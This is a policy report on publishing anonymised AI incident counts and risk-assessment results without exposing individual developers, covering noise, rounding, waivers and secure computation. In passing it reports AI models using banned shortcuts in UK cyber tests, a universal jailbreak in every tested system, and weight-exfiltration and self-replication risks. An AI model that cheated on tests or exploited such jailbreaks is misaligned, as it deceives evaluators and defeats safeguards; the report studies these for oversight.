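An incident count has to be published as a whole number, and rounding a noisy total of 14.36 gives 14, the true total. In BEA's simulations with investment spending, the noise changed detailed cells by about 3 percent on average. That could hide the exact value of a billion-dollar purchase to within tens of millions of dollars, but 3 percent of 14 incidents is less than half an incident.

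### Differential privacy

Unlike the methods so far, differential privacy does not depend on guesses about what readers know. The agency adds random noise, scaled so that including any one unit hardly changes the published result, whatever else a reader has found out.

Let D and D′ be two versions of the confidential data that are identical except that one includes a particular unit and the other doesn't. A publication method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

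Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stronger. With ε at 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the unit in the data as without it. A reader who sees the result can therefore learn only a little about whether the unit was there.

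The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The spread of the noise depends on its scale, b:

b = Δ / ε,

where Δ is the most that one unit can change the count. The probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b). Setting this probability to 5 percent gives

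t = b × ln 20 ≈ 3b,

so 95 percent of the time the published number is within about 3b of the truth.

If the unit is one incident, Δ is 1. With ε at 1, the noise scale is 1 and the 95 percent range is plus or minus 3. The total of 14 would usually appear as a number between 11 and 17, which is still useful. A rise to 22 would almost certainly still look like a rise.

But this protects the wrong thing. It stops a reader from learning whether one particular incident is in the data, while a competitor wants to know how many incidents A had. The guarantee weakens with each incident that a developer contributes. For all seven of A's, ε is effectively 7, and

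e^7 ≈ 1,100.

Some results could then be about 1,100 times as likely with A's incidents as without them, which is almost no protection. Frontier developers need protection for everything they reported, because the company itself has competitors, trade secrets and a reputation.

Protecting a whole developer requires a limit on how much one developer can add to the total, since otherwise Δ has no maximum. If the agency counts at most 10 incidents from each developer, Δ is 10, the scale is 10, and the range is plus or minus 30. The total of 14 could then appear as anything from −16 to 44, and the published figure would be below zero about 12 percent of the time. If the true count rose from 14 to 22 in the second year, there would be about a 31 percent chance that the published count went down.

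A lower limit reduces the noise but introduces a different error. With a limit of 5, A's 7 incidents count as 5, so the total before any noise is

5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12.

| Protected unit | Most it can add | Total before noise | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| One developer, limit of 5 | 5 | 12 | −3 to 27 |
| One developer, limit of 10 | 10 | 14 | −16 to 44 |

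*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same problem in US business statistics, where one large hospital or retailer may provide most of the jobs in a rural area. A high limit on each establishment's contribution adds too much noise, while a low limit undercounts the establishments that matter most.

The number of developers determines whether a figure is useful, because the noise depends on the limit per developer and stays the same however many developers there are. If 5,000 companies had reported 14,000 incidents, an error of 30 would be about 0.2 percent of the total. With five companies and 14 incidents, the error can be twice the total.

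Yearly reports make matters worse, because the ε values of separate releases add up. If Cal OES published a total each year for five years with ε at 1, a developer that contributed every year would have a combined ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148. To keep the combined value at 1, the agency would have to use 0.2 each year. The scale would then be

10 / 0.2 = 50,

and each total would have a range of plus or minus 150. The agency also couldn't reissue the same total with fresh noise, since readers could average the versions and get closer to the truth each time.

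Researchers have proposed weaker guarantees for businesses. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which concerns a US census of jobs and wages, aims to stop readers from telling apart values that are fairly close together. For A, this could hide whether it had 5 incidents or 9, but not that it had some. Most people know that large developers have incidents, so this is more realistic than hiding a developer's entire contribution. But even an uncertainty of two or three incidents per developer is large compared with a total of 14.

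### How statistical agencies choose

Statistical agencies have mostly used simpler methods for company data. BEA long relied on the p-percent rule to find unsafe cells and on suppression to hide them. It doesn't disclose its value of p. Bockrath and Yorgason left out some of their test results because these could have helped readers work out how much noise BEA planned to add. BEA also keeps confidential the fact that a company filed a survey. Cal OES may want to do the same for incident reports, at least until the developer says publicly that it filed one.

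British guidance recommends redesigning the table first. If unsafe cells remain, it recommends suppression for totals such as sales and controlled rounding for counts. Incident tables don't fit neatly into either category because their totals are small whole numbers.

The British rule forbids revealing the number of returns when there are fewer than five. If Cal OES turned it into a minimum of five contributors, even the total of 14 could not be published, because only four developers had any incidents in the invented data. A minimum of three would keep the 14, the 8 and the combined 6. For an industry of five companies, three is about as high as the minimum can go while leaving anything to publish.

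American practice changed in June 2026. BEA had planned to replace suppression with noise that month, starting with its foreign investment tables. But on June 4, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred noise at BEA and the Census Bureau. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. Six days later, BEA's *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026) used rounding, merged categories and ranges instead of suppression or noise. BEA also stopped producing its table of the number of investments by size, but gave no reason in the release.

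The order classes rounding as coarsening and defines noise as adding random values to data. Random rounding arguably fits both descriptions, and the order doesn't specify which category applies. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), most of its economic indicators already use suppression and won't be affected, but statistics for small areas and population groups may become less detailed.

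Part of the objection to noise was that the advanced techniques behind it are hard to explain. Census officials said this erodes trust in statistics, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that the order moves back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau itself had called insufficient after it reconstructed and identified individual records in simulated attacks.

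The order doesn't bind California, so Cal OES could still use noise. The critics' warning applies less to its report than to a census, because attackers on a census can combine very large numbers of detailed tables, while an incident report might contain three numbers. But attackers could still subtract figures found in company announcements and news stories from Cal OES's totals to infer confidential ones.

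For the invented data, the best choice is probably to publish a total of 14 incidents, 8 of loss of control and 6 of other types, and to use the same categories every year. The numbers are true, a legislator can understand them, and they pass the usual tests. If developers' own announcements made the exact total unsafe, Cal OES could round it or ask the exposed developer for written consent. Differential privacy would be worth reconsidering only if many more companies had to report.

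| Method | Protection for a developer | Information left in the invented table | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Good for hidden rows, but fails if readers can subtract known figures | Exact 14 and 8; gaps may move each year | Easy, though readers may ask why safe rows are missing |
| Merging types | Same as suppression | Exact 14, 8 and 6 every year; no separate figure for weight security | Very easy |
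| Pooling two years | Moderate | Five weight-security incidents, up to 24 months old; no yearly trend for that type | Very easy |
| Ranges of five | Uneven; depends on where the true number falls in its range | Rough sizes; a rise of 8 appears as 6 to 14 | Very easy |
| Random rounding, base 5 | Good, even if several developers share figures | A rise of 8 appears as 5, 10 or 15; rows may not add up | Fairly easy |
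| Controlled rounding, base 5 | Good, slightly weaker in very small tables | Similar to random rounding, but rows add up | Easy to read; hard to explain how the software chose the numbers |
| Cell key method, changes of up to one | Weak | Almost everything; rows may not add up | Hard |
| Random factor for each company | Very weak for small counts | Almost everything, after rounding to whole numbers | Fairly easy |
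| Differential privacy for one incident, ε = 1 | Weak for a developer with several incidents | Total within about 3; large rises still visible | Hard |
| Differential privacy for one developer, ε = 1 | Strong, whatever readers already know | Total within about 30, so almost nothing | Hard |

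## Pooling risk assessments and test results

The law doesn't require Cal OES to publish figures from developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. If it chose to, its staff would first have to turn the judgements in each summary into a set of short answers.

### Coding a judgement

Take the invented risk summary from a company whose newest model ran most of its training experiments. A coder might record it like this:

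| Question | Kind of answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI run most training experiments? | Yes or no | Yes |
| How likely is the model to copy its weights out unnoticed? | Ordered level | Unlikely |
| How confident are the assessors? | Ordered level | Moderate |
| How did they test this? | Method, from a list | Not stated |
| Does automated monitoring cover internal use? | Safeguard | Present, for 80 percent of sessions |
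| Did anyone outside the company review the assessment? | Yes or no | Not stated |

As with missing incident reports, "not stated" has to be counted separately from "no", because the company may have hired an outside reviewer without mentioning it in a short summary.

Yes-or-no questions work best when the answer is a matter of fact. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI developers to tick the emergency measures they had in place. The options included a live drill in the past 12 months, and a written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Almost any company could call itself well prepared, but it can't easily exaggerate whether it held a drill. However, a tick doesn't show whether the drill went well.

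Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, coded a larger body of prose. They scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, using a scale from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary), with a written description of each level. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The work produced 780 scores and more than 100,000 words of explanation. If five developers each filed four summaries a year, the same scheme would require

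5 × 4 × 65 = 1,300 scores a year,

so Cal OES would need a much shorter list of questions.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a policy "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so readers could judge for themselves. Cal OES couldn't do the same with confidential summaries, but it could publish its questions and coding instructions.

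The choice of questions can also change the result. Stelling and colleagues, who looked only at formal policies, gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also considered other safety work and gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

Ordered levels are easy to misuse because the gaps between them have no fixed size. Suppose Cal OES scored low, moderate and high risk as 1, 2 and 3, then averaged the five developers. Four lows and one high give

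(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 5 = 1.4,

and three lows and two moderates give 1.4 as well. The median is "low" in both cases. Only the number of developers at each level would show a legislator that one of them had reported a high risk.

A developer may also rate its own risks too low. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, expects online services to explain and support any rating of "low" or "negligible", according to *What can we learn*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of Ofcom's first-year review. Cal OES could record each summary's rating and whether the summary gives evidence for it.

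### Thresholds that differ between developers

Developers could report whether their models have crossed a danger threshold, but they write their own thresholds, so their answers may not be comparable. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of three companies and found large differences.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
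|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, "High" level | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
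| Anthropic | Nothing; its February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's. If Cal OES asked developers whether a model had crossed their cyber threshold, Anthropic could never answer yes. If Cal OES then published "1 of 5 developers crossed its cyber threshold", readers couldn't tell whether that company had a more dangerous model or just a stricter policy.

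Thresholds can also be vague about attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies often don't make clear whether they are assessing a model used by a novice or by an expert.

Two assessors can disagree even when they apply the same company's threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the risk report, thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A coder should therefore record the level of risk separately from whether the threshold was crossed, allow "uncertain" as an answer, and note who made each judgement.

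Comparisons between models cause a further problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous generation of models, total risk can keep growing while every assessment finds little change. Suppose each quarter's model is 5 percent riskier than the last, and all five developers consider 5 percent insignificant. After two years the risk has grown by

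1.05^8 − 1 = 48 percent,

and Cal OES could have truthfully published "5 of 5 developers report no significant added risk" eight times.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating misuse thresholds into a common unit, expected yearly harm:

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, would cause $20 million of harm if each success did $1 million of damage. If AI raised the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 3 percent, the harm would be $36 million, so AI would add $16 million. Cal OES could then ask every developer whether its model adds more than a set amount of harm. The inputs are very uncertain, however. Anterola and colleagues chose many of theirs for illustration, and found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any figure.

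Their proposal for automated AI research may be more useful for internal-use assessments. A developer would measure AI progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. Anterola and colleagues found that this test covers the wording all three companies use. Until developers all use such a test, Cal OES could publish "3 of 5 developers crossed a warning threshold they had set themselves", which at least makes the limitation clear.

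### Statements about "k of 5" developers

Suppose all five invented developers are large enough to file risk summaries, and Cal OES codes their answers as follows.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written emergency plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Live drill in the past year? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Crossed its own warning threshold? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
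| Monitors at least 90 percent of internal sessions? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Outside review of the assessment? | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 5 |

As with incidents, each developer can subtract its own answer from the total. The result is more revealing here because each developer can add only zero or one.

| Published total | What a developer that answered yes learns | What a developer that answered no learns |
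|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | (none did) | All four others said no |
| 1 of 5 | All four others said no | One of the four others said yes |
| 2 of 5 | One of the four others said yes | Two of the four others said yes |
| 3 of 5 | Two of the four others said yes | Three of the four others said yes |
| 4 of 5 | Three of the four others said yes | All four others said yes |
| 5 of 5 | All four others said yes | (none did) |

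A count of "5 of 5" or "0 of 5" reveals every company's answer to everyone. D, which held no drill, learns from "4 of 5" that all its competitors did. C, which had an outside review, learns from "1 of 5" that none of its competitors had one, and it might tell customers so. In both cases, the public can't tell which company is the exception.

Only "2 of 5" and "3 of 5" are safe to publish if each developer knows only its own answer, because no developer can then be certain of another's. Even with "3 of 5", C knows that three of its four competitors crossed a warning threshold. Without other information, it would have a 75 percent chance of being right if it guessed that a particular competitor had crossed one.

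More generally, let n be the number of developers and k the number that answered yes. The total is safe against any c developers that share their answers if

c + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − c − 1.

For the public, c is 0, so any total except 0 or n is safe. For a single developer, c is 1, so only totals of 2 and 3 are safe when n is 5. For a pair, c is 2, so k would have to be at least 3 and at most 2, and no exact total out of five is safe against every pair. For example, C and E both answered no to the threshold question. If they share their answers, they can work out from the total that A, B and D all crossed their thresholds.

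Public announcements work the same way. If B and E both advertise that they monitor at least 90 percent of sessions, everyone can tell from "2 of 5" that A, C and D monitor less. That could help an attacker choose a target.

With four developers, only "2 of 4" is safe against a single competitor, and with three, no total is safe. If competitors knew which three developers had crossed a threshold, Cal OES therefore couldn't safely publish how many of the three had good monitoring. Larger groups are much easier to protect. METR's comparison of 12 companies' published safety policies, which Anterola and colleagues cite, found capability thresholds in 9 of them. If the policies had been confidential, "9 of 12" would have been safe against any two of the companies working together.

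Publishing an unsafe total is sometimes harmless. All five developers would probably be happy for the public to know that they have written emergency plans. But if Cal OES published unanimous good news and withheld unanimous bad news, readers would soon learn to treat a missing figure as bad news.

The agency could avoid this by deciding in advance to publish only whether most developers answered yes. If it published "most developers held a drill", D would know that three or four of its competitors had, but couldn't be certain about any of them. The same would be true for any single developer, whatever the true total. Two developers who combined their answers could still identify others' answers, because C and E would learn as much from "most developers crossed a threshold" as from "3 of 5". The public would also lose information, since it couldn't see a rise from three developers to five.

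In *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), Ofcom pooled findings from 104 records it had requested from online services it regulates. Some findings use vague quantities. For example, techUK, a trade association, reports that many providers did not name a senior person responsible for the assessment. Such wording protects companies, but unless a regulator defines "many", readers can't tell whether the next year's results are better. Ofcom's larger pool makes exact counts safer. Digital Policy Alert reports that Ofcom notified 11 platforms of serious concerns, and knowing it was one of them would hardly help a platform identify the other ten.

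Repeating a question every quarter adds another risk. If "2 of 5" becomes "3 of 5" just after A announces a new monitoring system, most readers will guess both A's old answer and its new one.

Cal OES should also make clear whether it is counting developers or models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which all five models tried banned shortcuts. The models came from two developers, so the result could be reported as "5 of 5 models" or "2 of 2 developers". AISI named the models and gave the rate for each, based on 475 runs per model. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 percent. The pooled rate of 11 percent would not have shown that all of OpenAI's models cheated more often than either of Anthropic's.

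### The UK's pooled test results

AISI's earlier work is the best example of pooled results from frontier developers. The institute is part of a government department but is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with the companies, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on them. For its first two years, it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates AISI's first public overview to December 18, 2025.

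AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used research on more than 30 AI systems. It states that it aims to show trends, not to compare models or developers, and that it does not label specific models or companies. Because AISI ran its own tests, it could give different companies' models the same tasks, usually ten times each. This avoided relying on thresholds that differed by developer.

The results are now history, but they show what pooled tests can convey:

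- The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need one to three years of experience, rose from under 9 percent in late 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.
- On 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025.
- The length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months.

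AISI planned regular editions, but in October 2026 its website still linked to the first one. It had published updates on individual topics instead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on an estimate from February 2026. A doubling time of eight months means growth of

2^(12/8) = 2.8 times a year,

while 4.7 months means 5.9 times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than even the faster trend. Another update from AISI found that the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

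Incident counts could not have shown any of these trends. The Trends Report found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted, so a table of such incidents would have shown zero every year while the skills needed to do it improved more than tenfold. Testers also know how many attempts were made, which incident reports don't show. But the tests use simplified settings, and AISI warns that success in them may not carry over to the real world.

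### Whether readers can identify the models

Many of the report's charts include a "best-so-far" line, the highest score of any model released up to each date. The analysis below uses invented models and scores to test how well such a line protects anonymity.

| Model | Release | Score | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | February | 20% | 20% |
| Q | May | 35% | 35% |
| R | June | 30% | 35% |
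| S | September | 50% | 50% |

The public sees only a line that rises in February, May and September, but each new level is a single model's score, and anyone can look up release dates. If Q was the only major release in May, readers can infer that it scored 35 percent. R is better protected because it didn't set a record. Readers who know the institute tested it learn only that it scored 35 percent or less.

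Each step on the line is one model's score, so every step would fail a rule requiring at least three contributors. Removing the names would hide little, because readers could identify many models from the release dates on the horizontal axis. Plotting results by half-year would make it harder to tell which model a step represents, but the step's height would still be that model's score.

Real charts leave more doubt about which models AISI tested, because several companies may release models in the same month. For some older models, AISI tested a later version but plotted the first version's date. A later publication can remove some of this doubt. AISI's 2026 cyber update names Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and gives the length of task it could complete. However, the update used an 80 percent success rate and the 2025 chart used 50 percent, so readers can't match the two numbers directly.

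Even if readers can recognise the models, AISI didn't break its promise, which was only that it would not label them. Companies also often publish test scores themselves. But Cal OES couldn't copy the format for confidential filings, because the best score at any time belongs to one developer.

A fitted trend reveals less about individual models than a line through record results. When AISI recalculated its 4.7-month estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate reveals little about any single model. A regulator would also have to leave out all of one developer's models together, which could change the result more.

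### What pooling hid

The largest loss was in the results on safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. That is an "n of n" statement, so readers can apply it to any company whose model they know AISI tested. But the safeguards varied widely in strength. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break the safeguards of "Model A" and more than seven hours to break those of "Model B", released six months later.

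Averaging the two times would give about three and a half hours, which describes neither model. AISI instead published both times without names, and explained that such differences usually depend on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Readers could see that some companies had done much better than others, but a hospital or ministry choosing a model couldn't tell which. The report mentions safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic just before it compares the two models, so a reader might guess that Model B came from one of them, but the text doesn't confirm it.

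Pooling did preserve one useful finding about these differences. Using data from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, with capability accounting for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Even without knowing any model's name, policymakers can learn from this result that they shouldn't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

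A line showing the best score so far suits capabilities because the most capable model shows what AI can now do. For safeguards, the weakest system often matters more, since an attacker can choose which system to use. To show how exposed the public is, a regulator would therefore have to publish the lowest score, which belongs to a single developer and is the score that developer would most want to keep secret.

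## Publishing by consent, by advance notice or to a restricted audience

Any method that hides which developer had the lowest safeguard score also hides the score. The same problem affects the two weight-security incidents in the invented table. A regulator can publish such figures only if the developers consent or if it has announced in advance that it will not protect them. Otherwise, it can show the records to a few trusted readers or let developers compute a total together without showing their records to anyone.

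### Waivers

A waiver is a contributor's written consent to publication that may reveal its data. Under Britain's Statistics of Trade Act, a table may disclose information about a business only if that business gives express written consent, according to the Government Analysis Function. American rules varied by agency in 2005, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis very rarely asked companies for waivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics needed its Commissioner's approval before relying on consent. The National Agricultural Statistics Service accepted waivers for its regular crop and livestock reports but not for its Census of Agriculture.

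NASS had the most detailed procedure. It first had to decide that publication was in the industry's interest. All the parties at risk then had to agree, and any of them could revoke its consent later. NASS renewed the agreements every five years.

In the invented table, A and B each had one weight-security incident. If both sign a waiver, Cal OES can publish all four numbers: 2, 8, 4 and the total of 14. If B refuses, Cal OES has to withhold the 2. It also has to withhold the 4 for deception, even though that number passed every test, because readers could otherwise work out the 2 from the total.

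Even asking for consent can disclose something. If Cal OES approached only A and B after reading the reports, A would realise that the row had failed a test. Since A had one incident itself, it could guess that only one other developer had any. A safer procedure would be:

1. Before the year begins, send every developer the same consent form, covering every type of incident.
2. After coding the reports, list the developers that each unsafe cell would expose, including any that readers could expose by subtraction.
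3. Publish the cell only if every developer on its list has signed.
4. State how many cells remain blank for lack of consent, without naming the developers that refused.

The developers that sign may also be unrepresentative. Suppose Cal OES offers to publish each developer's count under its own name, and only C, D and E accept. The average of the named counts is

(2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1,

while the true average for all five is 14 / 5 = 2.8. A reader who saw only the named counts would think incidents were much rarer than they are.

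Publishing the counts of the three developers that consented would also expose A and B, the two that refused. Readers could subtract those three counts from the published total and find that A and B had 11 incidents between them. B could then subtract its own 4 and learn that A had 7. Under a rule like NASS's, A and B would count as parties at risk, and Cal OES would need their agreement too.

The right to revoke consent can make the bias worse. A developer could consent while it has one incident a year and withdraw when it has nine, so its published record would include only the good years. Attentive readers would probably take the withdrawal as a sign of a bad year, but they couldn't tell how many incidents there were. Cal OES could reduce this problem by accepting withdrawals only for years that haven't started.

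California's law doesn't set out a procedure for waivers. A developer can presumably give up protection for its own trade secrets, since it could publish them itself, but it can't waive the exclusions for public safety and national security. A figure that names a company is not "anonymized", so it would fit awkwardly in the annual report, but the developer could publish it separately.

New York's law allows more discretion over what to publish than California's does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the annual report to include anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, as well as "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". The office could use this last clause to publish figures with a developer's consent, or to pool the risk assessments that California's law leaves out of its report. It would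 still have to respect much the same exclusions as California's.

### Advance notice

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has long had the problem that Cal OES now faces, because only a few companies supply some kinds of fuel and the largest dominate the totals. For most of its confidential surveys, EIA applies the pq rule and withholds unsafe cells. For some energy supply data, it decided to publish the unsafe cells too, because withholding them would remove too much information.

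*Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* describes the procedure as of 2005:

1. EIA announces the proposed policy in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and asks for comments.
2. It considers the comments and decides whether to adopt the policy.
3. It explains the policy when it asks the Office of Management and Budget to approve the survey.
4. It warns companies in the survey materials that some statistics may come from fewer than three respondents, or mostly from one or two large ones, so a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate a company's figures.

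Publication doesn't require the companies' consent, but they can object before the decision and they get a warning before they report. EIA still keeps each company's form confidential and doesn't publish names next to figures.

EIA first adopted this policy for some petroleum statistics in 1986. It extended the policy to all confidential data from its petroleum supply surveys in January 2004, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2004). By then, the surveys covered more products, and many of them had fewer companies reporting, so suppression would have removed a growing share of the tables. EIA emailed the companies about the proposal and received one letter, which didn't comment on the policy.

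Electricity companies objected more. In 2002, EIA proposed to stop protecting tables based on confidential data at least three years old, and sent the proposal to more than 6,000 survey respondents. The Department of Energy (2003) counted nine sets of comments in favour, nine against and one neutral. Opponents argued that fuel prices and plant costs change slowly, so old figures could still reveal current ones. One also objected that companies had supplied the data relying on assurances of confidentiality. EIA limited the change to kinds of data that it no longer collected in confidence, for which the newest company figures were already public.

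EIA has also separated sensitive questions from less sensitive ones within a single survey. In its *Policy Statement; Solicitation of Comments on the Disclosure Limitation Policy* (2004), which concerned alternative-fuel vehicles, EIA asked whether the chance that someone could estimate a respondent's data was "an acceptable risk" to respondents. Companies had told EIA staff that their projections for the coming year were more sensitive than their past figures. EIA was already protecting statistics based on the projections but not those based on past figures. It received no formal comments, and its *Policy Statement; Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information* (2004) confirmed this practice. For makers of solar and geothermal equipment, EIA continued to protect only financial data.

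The practice is still growing. In 2012, EIA proposed to stop protecting figures on biodiesel production and stocks (Federal Register, 2012). EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026), an application to renew the surveys, contains nearly the same warning as the 2005 procedure. It also extends the policy to the raw materials that biofuel plants use, partly because the industry had repeatedly asked for more detail. The only comment on the public notice came from BEA, which supported the changes.

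### Whether AI laws allow the same policy

EIA gave up protections it had chosen to apply. Cal OES has less freedom, because the statute itself excludes anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and warning developers can't change that. The agency could still use notice and comment to decide which figures the exclusions cover. It could publish an empty version of its table, announce that it thinks the exclusions don't cover plain counts by type, and ask developers to explain any specific harm they expect.

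The undefined word "anonymized" might also be an obstacle. If it protects developers from competitors as well as from the public, the policy would be legally doubtful. A developer could ask a court to decide, and the agency would be in a stronger position if it had consulted openly and answered objections.

Cal OES has no time to do this before its first report. EIA's petroleum policy took two months from proposal to adoption, and the first California report is due on January 1, 2027. The electricity companies' complaint suggests that a new policy should apply only to incidents that developers report after the announcement. Cal OES could publish a cautious total in January 2027, consult during the spring, and apply the new policy to incidents reported in the second half of the year.

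EIA's distinction between past and projected figures would also suit AI. Incident counts describe past events, while an internal-use risk assessment may reveal how a developer plans to use its newest models. A regulator could stop protecting incident counts but keep protecting answers from the risk assessments.

### Access for a few readers

Statistical agencies also let approved researchers read records that the public can't see. BEA gives some of them the status of "Special Sworn Employee". They work on its premises with data on individual companies and swear to keep it as confidential as BEA's own staff must. At the NASS data lab in Washington, the process had four steps in 2005:

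1. A researcher submits a proposal for approval.
2. The researcher signs a confidentiality form and becomes subject to the same penalties as the agency's staff.
3. The researcher works in the lab while NASS staff monitor it.
4. NASS staff check everything that leaves the lab for disclosure.

NORC's *Data Protection Toolkit (DPT)* (2024), which reports interviews with 15 people who work with government data, notes that researchers now apply to the 16 main federal statistical agencies and units through a shared process. One federal official was uneasy about how much help agencies have to give researchers. Cal OES would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it is an emergency-response agency and would need staff who could run a secure room and check results.

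The final check is also a serious obstacle with so few incidents. In 2005, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality didn't let researchers take out any table that had a cell with fewer than 100 observations. Under that rule, researchers couldn't take out any count from the invented data. Cal OES could set a lower limit, but a researcher's table would still have to pass the same tests as Cal OES's own tables.

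Researchers would gain more from reading the descriptions than from making new tables. They could compare causes, notice that several developers had misunderstood the same failure, and report this in words. But readers can sometimes work out confidential figures from words. Suppose a researcher writes that monitoring failed in most of the 14 incidents, which means at least eight. If developer A had seven of these incidents and monitoring failed in only one of them, A can work out that it failed in all seven incidents at other developers. Staff who check the text would have to test such sentences as carefully as numbers.

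For an international assessment, a few cleared members of the writing team could read the records and publish only findings that the regulator had checked, but citizenship rules may prevent this. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* concerns the forms people must complete before using the agency's confidential data. PRIA's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data*, a summary by a service that tracks federal regulations, lists a data access agreement, training, a non-disclosure agreement and proof of US citizenship for work at EIA's headquarters. A state with a citizenship rule like EIA's would exclude most of a team drawn from 30 countries.

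Cleared members would also know things they couldn't tell their co-authors, and might have to refuse to explain to them why a sentence had changed. Outside readers would have to trust both the cleared members and the regulator that checked their text, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic had to trust METR.

State law makes this kind of access even harder. To meet the California Legislature's need-to-know limit on the internal-use reports, an academic would probably have to join the agency's staff, at least temporarily, and do state work that requires access to those reports. Writing an international assessment might not count as such work.

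New York's wording is looser. Its office can give access to "personnel authorized to know the information", and it can send both incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities". The act doesn't define that term, which might cover a foreign government's AI institute but is hard to read as covering an independent panel of scientists. A New York official could therefore brief another government more easily than a panel writing an international report.

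### Computing a total without sharing the records

Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another or to an operator. Addition is the simplest case. Suppose A, B and C want to add up their incident counts of 7, 4 and 2:

1. Each developer splits its count into three numbers between 0 and 99, called shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the sum of all three ends in its count. For example, A uses 31, 58 and 18, which add up to 107.
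2. Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each developer adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the last two digits.
4. Everyone adds the three announced numbers. The last two digits are the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 31 | 58 | 18 | 107 | 07 |
| B's shares | 62 | 15 | 27 | 104 | 04 |
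| C's shares | 45 | 90 | 67 | 202 | 02 |
| Announced number | 38 | 63 | 12 | 113 | 13 |

The total is 13, which is correct. B received only the share 58 from A, and 58 was equally likely whatever A's count was, so B learns nothing about A's count from that share.

The cryptography hides the inputs from whoever runs the calculation, but it doesn't protect the total. B can subtract its own 4 incidents from the total of 13 and conclude that A had at most 9, just as it could if a regulator had published the total. Someone still has to check whether the total is safe to publish.

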